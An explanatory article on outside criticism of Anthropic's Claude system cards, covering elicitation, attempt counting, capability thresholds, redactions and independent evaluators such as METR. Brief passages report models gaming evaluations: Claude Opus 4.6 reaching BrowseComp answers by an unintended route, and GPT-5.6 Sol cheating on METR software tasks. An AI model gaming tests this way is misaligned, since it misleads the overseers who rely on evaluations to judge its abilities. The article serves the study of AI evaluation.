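# Outside criticism of gaps and redactions in Anthropic's Claude system cards

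## What a Claude system card contains and who examines it

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, publishes a system card with each model. The card reports the model's capabilities, the safety tests Anthropic ran and its reasons for releasing the model. Other developers publish similar documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives the usual argument for them, which is that they show outsiders how a company tests its models. This helps build public trust and lets third parties check the work.

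Critics of Anthropic's cards dispute whether third parties can check the work. Several rate the company's documents above its rivals' but still find that they cannot verify the conclusions from what Anthropic publishes.

### The Claude 4 card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025 with a single system card. The *System Card* (2025) is more than 120 pages long, and most of it is not about weapons or catastrophes.

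The early chapters deal with everyday misuse. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of prompts that plainly broke its usage rules, such as a request for ransomware that spreads through a company network, and had an automatic grader score the replies. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of the prompts. Anthropic also sent a matching set of innocent questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home, to check that the models did not refuse too much. The next tests cover Claude as an agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. They include tests of its resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

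Two chapters were new to Anthropic's cards: an alignment assessment, which looks for deception and hidden goals, and an assessment of the model's welfare. Another chapter covers reward hacking, where a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

Critics mostly argue over the last chapter, which is about 35 pages long. It contains the dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. In this card they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to carry out AI research without human help. Most entries describe what the test involved, what score would cause concern, and what the models scored.

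Anthropic has since added a footnote to the card, in July 2025, and corrected the figures for one coding test, in September, according to the change log at the front.

### From a test to a release decision

Anthropic runs the tests in that last chapter under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy dating from September 2023 that sets required safeguards and reports according to a model's capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force for Claude 4, describes the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

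Those safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2. Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3 is meant to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to keep outsiders from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

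Anthropic must move a model up to the stricter tier when the model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic based its Claude 4 decision on the second condition.

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. In one test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources; the other groups also had Claude, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Anthropic compared the scores to find the uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Its threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5×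 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model (control group: 25%) | 63% | 42% |
| Uplift | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Line for acceptable risk | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| Anthropic's reading | Too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 | Does not meet the ASL-3 bar |
| Safeguards at release | ASL-3 | ASL-2 |

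Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the gap too small to clear the model. That seems right for a trial of this size. With so few people in each group, and a margin of 13 points on both the Opus 4 average and the control average, the true ratio could easily be above 2.8. Results on two long virology tasks also supported caution. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one, above the 80% mark that Anthropic took as a sign that a model needs ASL-3, and 0.72 on the other, in a middle range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

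Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a capability report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then choose the safety level. For Claude 4, the testers tried several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The final capability report included the scores from all of these snapshots. The card mostly shows results for the final, released model, so it leaves out some of the results the decision-makers received, even before anyone withholds sensitive details.

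A system card reports test results, compares them with a threshold, and uses that comparison to justify a level of safeguards. Some critics doubt the tests, since a model's score understates what it can do if the testers gave it too few attempts or poor tools. Others accept the score but ask where the threshold came from, or why the result justifies the safeguards Anthropic chose.

### The documents around the card

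The Claude 4 card is mainly about the models. A separate report from the same month, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), makes the detailed case that the new safeguards were good enough. Anthropic redacted parts of the internal report before publishing it, for reasons that included protecting proprietary information and keeping useful details from attackers.

On its Transparency Hub website, Anthropic (2026) condenses each card into a short, plain-language summary and refers readers to the card for the rest. The summaries leave out much of the detail. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, reports that the model scored close to Claude Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but does not give the scores.

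Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the RSP. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also replaces fixed lists of controls for future models with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, now uses the term ASL only as a name for the protections on existing models.

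The rewrite also introduced the risk report, a periodic document, published with redactions, in which Anthropic argues for its estimate of the catastrophic risk its models pose. Earlier reports had covered only sabotage by AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. Unlike a card, it assesses the company's safeguards together with its models, covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its own staff use, and ends each risk category with an overall judgment, such as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirms that the company publishes a card with every release and a risk report every three to six months.

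As a result, a recent card no longer contains the whole safety argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting in ways its developers did not intend) as low, and refers readers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the assessment behind that rating. The report's misalignment chapter is more than sixty pages long, and anyone who wants to check the rating has to read it as well as the card.

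The thresholds for weapons also have new names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, defines CB-1 as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

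### Four ways for information to be missing

Complaints about gaps in these documents can run together situations that need different remedies, and Anthropic's own publications provide an example of each.

In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of its own because it had prioritized biological risks. It relied instead on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership that began in February 2024, but Anthropic does not publish the findings. The agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic.

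A system card can also give a figure without explaining it. Anthropic attributes the 2.8× and 5× thresholds in the uplift trial to its threat analysis, but does not include that analysis alongside them. Readers can see whether each model fell above or below the thresholds, but cannot check how Anthropic derived them.

Unlike all of these, a redaction should leave a visible mark. The contents page of the February 2026 risk report, for example, lists one appendix as "Appendix redacted". Since July 2026, the RSP has required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a risk report, and the company aims to give a brief reason for each.

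A redaction mark is useful because readers who see that text is missing know to ask about it. When a card does not mention a subject, outsiders usually cannot tell whether Anthropic never ran a test or withheld the result, unless the company says so, as it did for chemical and nuclear risks. A missing test calls for more testing, while an unexplained threshold may need only a page of reasoning. For results and passages too sensitive to publish, the realistic option is to let an outside reviewer see them and report back.

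### Who reads the documents, and what they get to see

Most outside readers have only what Anthropic publishes. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, follows AI companies' safety practices and has reviewed their dangerous-capability evaluations test by test. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) compiles a transparency index, and its *Anthropic Transparency Report* goes through the index indicator by indicator. For the indicator on how the developer acquires its training data, the scorers quote the relevant passage of the Claude 4 card and decide whether it earns the point.

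The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) belongs to Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a study in which a team led by Michael A. Riegler compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team did not test the models. MCNAIR, another group working from public evidence, examined only Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Some individual commentators also read the documents in full as they appear. The best known is probably Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* covers the 186-page August 2026 edition.

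By contrast, Anthropic gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, non-public evidence under agreed terms. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. For its review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again had the unredacted text and other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. When it checked the review before publication, the reviewers made minor edits in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

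Readers of public documents see only part of the evidence but can publish what they like about it, while METR has seen more but until recently needed Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic loosened that requirement in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. SecureBio had earlier written several of the biology tests in the Claude 4 card. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days after the announcement but under the old terms, because METR had agreed to the work beforehand.

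## How hard the models were pushed in testing

A model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on both the model and how testers run the test, including which tools they give the model, how long they let it work and how many tries they allow. Researchers call this elicitation. Poor elicitation, or underelicitation, results in a score below the model's real ability.

Anthropic mostly uses these tests to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, or cannot do it well enough to need stronger safeguards. Those conclusions depend on low scores being accurate, but a low score proves only that the model failed under the conditions of the test. A high score is stronger evidence, because it usually proves that the model can do the task even if the test was clumsy.

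### How the same model gets different scores

A test might require a model to find a security flaw in a program. In the simplest version, the testers paste the program into a prompt and grade the reply. The model can't run the program, so it has to guess what the code does. With a command line and a debugger, it can check its guesses.

Tools like these can greatly change a result. When Meta ran language models through CyberSecEval 2, its set of cybersecurity tests, they did poorly, and Meta concluded that such models still needed to improve. When other researchers repeated the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

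A model with tools also needs agent software, called a scaffold or harness, that runs each command the model writes, returns the output, and trims the record when it grows too long for the model to read. A harness that trims the wrong things can make a capable model look forgetful. Outside testers may not know how to use a developer's software most effectively, so OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

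Testers also limit how much work a model can do, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens partway through a task fails it, even if it was on course to succeed. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason. The highest setting doesn't always give the best score. In a June 2026 correction to the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic noted that the model did best at "high" effort, not "max", on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

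A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as giving up early or writing the right answer in a format that the automatic grader rejects. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argues that companies understate their models' abilities when they count such cases as failures, because real users can fix them, for example by telling the model to keep going.

Safeguards can also lower a model's score. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two models differ only in their safeguards, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, but paddo says the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

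### Counting attempts

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to work out exactly. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If a model succeeds one time in ten, p is 0.1, and its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore about 65%.

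| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 97% | over 99% |

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that developers can probably raise a 10% success rate much further without great difficulty.

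By 2025 Anthropic was using pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, for its AI research tasks and for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Testers can run each task many times under pass@1, but they average the results instead of counting the best one.

The choice can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company will strengthen its safeguards if a model solves half the tasks in a test, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each one per attempt. It scores about 10% under pass@1, which is below the threshold, but about 65% under pass@10, which is above it. Stein-Perlman criticized one evaluation of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on these grounds. He thought its threshold was too high for a test that gave credit only for single attempts.

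Google DeepMind, for example, first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, using single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

Readers can't calculate pass@k from an average score alone. A model that averages 10% on a ten-task test has a pass@10 of 65% if each attempt at any task has a 10% chance of success, but only 10% if it always solves one task and never solves the other nine. Readers need either the success rate on each task or the pass@k figure itself.

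Stein-Perlman agreed with Anthropic's original reasoning and thought using pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified was probably unreasonable. He acknowledged that someone at Anthropic whom he considered reasonable disagreed, and that he could not yet state that person's view in a way they would accept. He did not set out the argument.

The case for single attempts probably depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If a model writes ten versions of a program and a timer shows which runs fastest, the user can simply keep that one. If it writes ten laboratory plans and only one works, the user may need months of experiments to find out which. Reliability also matters to a company that wants to know whether a model could replace a researcher, since few would employ a researcher whose work was wrong nine times out of ten.

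Stein-Perlman has the better argument on AI research tasks with automatic scoring, because picking the best attempt takes almost no effort. The same is true of many cyberattacks, where the attacker soon finds out whether the attack worked. The answer is less clear for biology. Publishing per-task success rates over many runs would largely avoid the dispute, because readers could then calculate either measure.

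### The RE-Bench comparison

In 2025, Stein-Perlman's main evidence against Anthropic came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks built by METR. A score of 1 corresponds very roughly to the work of a human expert, and higher scores are possible.

Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on some of these tasks and the previous model, Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. But METR had already tested Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks and got 0.51.

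| | Sonnet 3.6 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's score | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| METR's score | 0.51 | – |

In Anthropic's tests, the newer model beat the older one by 0.03. The two testers' results for the same model differed by 0.30, ten times as much. Anyone who used Anthropic's figures to judge how close Sonnet 3.7 was to an expert could have been badly misled.

In the Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic attributed the mismatch to "internal infrastructural differences" that made its scores not directly comparable with METR's, and said it aimed to reduce these differences in a future release. Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation. He thought Anthropic should have given METR's results and explained how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation and how much from the way each group calculated its scores. He wrote that if weaker elicitation was the main cause, Anthropic's results were close to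 meaningless.

He also conceded that METR's reporting method looked complicated and that he had not investigated it, which is a real weakness in his case. If METR reported the best of several runs and Anthropic reported an average, part of the gap would come from how the scores were calculated rather than from better prompts or tools. But readers of the card couldn't tell whether this was so, and Anthropic could have explained it in a paragraph.

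Anthropic also ran very few trials. On one task it reported results from only four, even though scores varied widely between trials. With four trials, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is half the typical spread between individual trials, so a difference as small as 0.03 could easily be chance. Halving the standard error again would take sixteen trials.

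None of this proves that Anthropic chose the wrong safeguards for Sonnet 3.7. METR's higher score for the older model was still only about half of the expert level. Stein-Perlman concluded more broadly that companies reported abilities substantially, and sometimes massively, weaker than their models' true abilities. He called his examples cherry-picked and said there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large errors can happen, but not how common they were. Both Sonnet models are also long out of date, so the examples are weak evidence of how well Anthropic tests its current ones.

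### When a higher score is wrong

Generous testing can also make a model look better than it is. A model with internet access can look up facts, but it may also find the answers to the test.

Anthropic found this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online. In a correction to that model's card, Anthropic reported that an improved check had flagged 11 cases in which the model, running as a team of agents, had reached the answer by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a small change that Anthropic could measure only because it had checked for such cases.

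The effect can be much larger. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, but counting every such run as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

Most tests also differ from real work in ways that favour the model. A task that takes an hour and fits into a few files doesn't require the model to keep track of a large project for weeks. So even a well-run test can overstate how useful a model is in practice, while a badly run test hides part of what the model can do. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel out.

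### What a reader would need to know

To judge how hard Anthropic pushed a model, a reader would need the following for each important test:

- the version of the model, including whether it had safety training and which safeguards were on
- the tools and agent software, and whether the model had internet access
- the effort setting and the limit on tokens or time
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether the score is an average, the best result or the share of tasks with at least one success
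- the number of runs that failed for reasons such as early stopping, bad formatting or broken software, and what the testers did about them
- any higher score that another tester obtained on the same task, with an explanation of the difference

It would also help to know whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If doubling the token budget doesn't raise the score, the reader can be fairly confident that it reflects what the model can do with that setup. If the score keeps rising, the published figure is only a minimum.

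Very little of this would help someone build a weapon. Knowing that a model had ten attempts and two million tokens would not show anyone how to grow a virus. Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for companies to report their results and explain how they interpret them, but accepted that better elicitation would take more work.

Commercial testers already publish some of these details. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the effort setting in its title, along with the fallback setting, which governs what happens when Fable's safeguards pass a request to another model. The model scored 65 on the firm's index, against a median of 40 for comparable models. The analysis also shows that the score took a lot of computing. The model produced 275 million tokens, against a median of 72.8 million, and took about 44 minutes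 and $26.54 per task.

Anthropic has sometimes been specific too. The Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 gave the budget for one test as one million tokens, and six days after publication Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. The difference matters a lot for interpreting the score, and readers learned of the mistake only because Anthropic had stated a budget.

### What the newest cards disclose

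The September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 specifies which version of the model Anthropic used in several tests. Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent and computer user without the additional safeguards that protect the public product. It used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. These choices keep the safeguards from hiding what the model itself will or can do.

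Anthropic's summary of the results on weapons, AI research and cyberattacks gives no attempt counts or token budgets and relies heavily on comparisons between models. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every evaluation Anthropic reported. In biology, it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons.

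Comparisons of this kind can still be valid despite poor elicitation if Anthropic tested every model in the same way, because all of them would be equally handicapped. But they are much weaker evidence of how capable the models are in absolute terms. In the RE-Bench case, Anthropic may well have been right that Sonnet 3.7 was slightly better than Sonnet 3.6, even if its scores for both were far too low.

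For AI research, Anthropic also relies on evidence from its own work. Its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Poor elicitation is less of a worry here, because Anthropic's researchers use the models every day and have good reason to get the most out of them. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement the way they could rerun a public benchmark.

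The Opus 5.5 card includes an outside assessment by METR, written under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

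In its summary, Anthropic describes the external test findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. METR is more careful, explaining that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but ten days of testing on five tasks is weak evidence that nobody could have gotten better performance from the model.

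METR's work on earlier models in 2026 shows why outside testing has become harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It also misread subtle instructions at times and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could not set an upper limit with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones. Once a model does this well, running the same tests with more attempts or better tools can't establish the upper limit of its abilities.

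For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This gave it far more data than it could have collected in ten business days. But if Anthropic's testing understated the model's abilities, the error would have carried over into METR's assessment. METR also ran a few tests of its own and could read the model's reasoning in them. This helps with elicitation because it makes it easier to tell whether a model lacked an ability or only misunderstood the task.

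The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. The two are again one model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR (2026) states in its contribution to the card that it tested an early snapshot and that its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic.

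The date matters because a model can change during training. With Claude 4, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. METR directs readers to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

The new card's most useful disclosure about elicitation comes from a biology exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a hard problem with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in a scenario involving rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made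 with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The teams also reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular product surfaces and to tool use, and noted that they did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the problems, which readers need to know about, but the passages Mowshowitz quotes don't include an estimate of how much better the teams would have done with working tools. That matters because Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2, and faulty tools would tend to make a model look less capable.

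Other weaknesses seem to come from the model itself. It cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Better software might not fix these problems, though an expert user could discard many of the bad ideas. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and doubts that exercises like this one will reveal the danger in advance.

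## How test results become a safety conclusion

A score from a well-run test does not by itself show whether a model is safe to release. Someone has to decide what score would be worrying and explain why a lower one means the danger is absent. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaint about AI companies' reports was that they usually did not explain how they got from scores to conclusions. He ranked this above poor elicitation.

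In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly enough on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic uses a rule-in test to show that a model has the ability, so the bar is higher and the test often involves human participants. Most of the card's tests are rule-out tests. A high score on one of these doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic then needs other evidence to clear the model.

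Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI did not explain how it knew o3 wasn't already past that point. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave a threshold for most of its biology tests, which makes its reasoning easier to check. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman wrote that his site was approximately the only analysis of these evaluations that he knew of.

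### Which tests cleared Sonnet 4

Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic did not explain how it determined that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, or which tests the decision depended on. In the card, Anthropic lists six tests for this threshold and reports a seventh, on evading DNA screening, without assigning it to a level.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 4's result | Position |
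|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon planning trial | 2.8× uplift | 1.70× | Below |
| Questioning by biosecurity specialists | None fixed | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Specialists' judgment |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out; over 80% rules it in | 55% and 63.5% | In between |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Higher than the experts' average | Above |
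| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Below |
| Evading DNA screening | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | No workable design that also evaded screening | Below |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory biology questions) | Human level on all four tasks | Nearing human level on three | Below |

The virology tasks are the most awkward result for Anthropic. Both scores fell between 50% and 80%, and they had to be below 50% to clear the model. Anthropic commented only that Sonnet 4 remained below 80%. It had been plainer about the previous model. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* acknowledged that a score of 69.7% on a long virology task could neither rule ASL-3 out nor rule it in.

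Several of the other tests were of little use for ruling out dangerous capabilities. The image questions no longer worked because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Anthropic considered the knowledge questions unreliable because human graders scored them, and it had already declared LAB-Bench invalid for this purpose. The DNA screening result was below the threshold, but that test covers only one part of making a weapon.

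That leaves the planning trial and the specialists, a team from Deloitte who questioned the model over three days. Anthropic mentions both in its summary of the Sonnet 4 results, so Stein-Perlman's criticism is slightly too strong. But Anthropic does not say how much weight it gave each, or why they outweighed the virology scores. The trial also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

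The trial's result depends heavily on the grading, too. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure was 1.53× after Deloitte updated its rubric. That change is more than three times as large as the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 under the new rubric. Anthropic still kept the acceptable-risk threshold at 2.8×. If that threshold was right under the old rubric, it isn't obviously right under the new one.

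Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as sensitive, so its internal report may well contain a better argument. But Anthropic could have named the decisive tests without revealing anything dangerous, as it did elsewhere in the card when it called one set of AI research tests "load-bearing".

### Why "less capable than Opus 4" is not enough

Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman noted, this doesn't mean that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. The comparison does not show where either model stands relative to the threshold for stronger safeguards. If the threshold lies between them, only Opus 4 needs those safeguards, but if Opus 4 is well past it, Sonnet 4 could be past it too. Anthropic did not know which was true, so it could not use Opus 4 as a reference for judging another model.

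The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also varied a lot. Opus 4 scored 28 points higher on one virology task but less than 9 points higher on the other, and the two models tied on the knowledge questions.

Sonnet 3.7 is a better point of comparison because Anthropic had judged it to be safely below the threshold. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7. But this argument depends on Anthropic having judged Sonnet 3.7 correctly, and at the time Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

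Comparing each model with the one before also lets small gains add up unnoticed. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when it discussed a creative biology test in the Claude 4 card. Because gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold, it did not treat the test as strong evidence against the higher ASL-4 level. It did not apply the same caution to its comparisons for Sonnet 4.

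Comparison has since become Anthropic's standard method. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It reserved the expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the right level of safeguards was less clear. Skipping the trials makes sense for the stronger models, because they get the safeguards whether or not anyone has proved them dangerous.

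For weaker models, the comparison still needs direct evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model under ASL-2, scored 0.76 on one of the virology tasks, far above Sonnet 4's 0.55 and just short of the 0.8 threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic included the score in its table of ASL-2 results and still concluded that models at that level contributed little catastrophic risk, even if attackers had full access. It also acknowledged significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and later models. It did not know how skilled the likely attackers were, experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory skill mattered, and it could test models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

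### The missing cyber result

Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity at any safety level and relied on its own judgment instead. In the Claude 4 card, it concluded that the models did not have catastrophically risky cyber abilities.

Anthropic named two kinds of test as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. The first was a set of four hacking challenges spread across several connected machines. Opus 4 solved two and Sonnet 4 solved one, while the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The second used three cyber ranges, which are practice networks of 25 to 50 computers. A model had to find its way through the network and steal specific data, using attack software designed by experts. Anthropic considered the ranges its most realistic test of whether a model could run a cyberattack by itself.

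Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 3.7 achieved every objective in two of the three ranges, stealing all the target data. For Opus 4, it gave no figures and wrote only that the model had "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. It did not test Sonnet 4 on the ranges.

Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well, which is likely but not certain. Sonnet 3.7 had up to five attempts at each range, so on the two it completed, "higher" might mean that Opus 4 succeeded more often. On the third, Opus 4 might have taken only a little more of the data than Sonnet 3.7 did, or it might have taken all of it, which would mean it had beaten the entire test. A reader can't tell which happened.

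A high score is less alarming because the networks were vulnerable by design and the attack software did part of the work. But Anthropic wrote that success on the ranges, combined with strong low-level hacking skills, could indicate significant potential to help both novices and experts. It therefore needed to give the result and explain why it was not worrying.

Anthropic had also published a clearer rule a few months earlier. It ran only easy and medium challenges on Sonnet 3.7, and said it would add harder ones if a model solved medium challenges in networks, attacks on remote servers, and at least one other category. Judging by the Claude 4 card's figures, Opus 4 appears to have met this condition. Anthropic did run hard challenges on Opus 4, which solved 3 of 14. But Anthropic did not mention the earlier rule or say how many a model would have to solve to cause concern.

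Anthropic's reporting on the ranges has improved. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives them a section of about three pages.

### A retired test returns

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, made by the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic used four of its tasks, which cover reading figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning gene cloning. A model reaches the threshold if it performs at or above human level on all four.

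In the Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the next card, Anthropic used the benchmark again with the same threshold and did not mention that statement. Opus 4 reached human level on three tasks but fell well short on reading figures. Stein-Perlman summarised this as Anthropic saying that its models were below the threshold. Anthropic did not say so quite as directly, but a reader would conclude it from the threshold and the scores.

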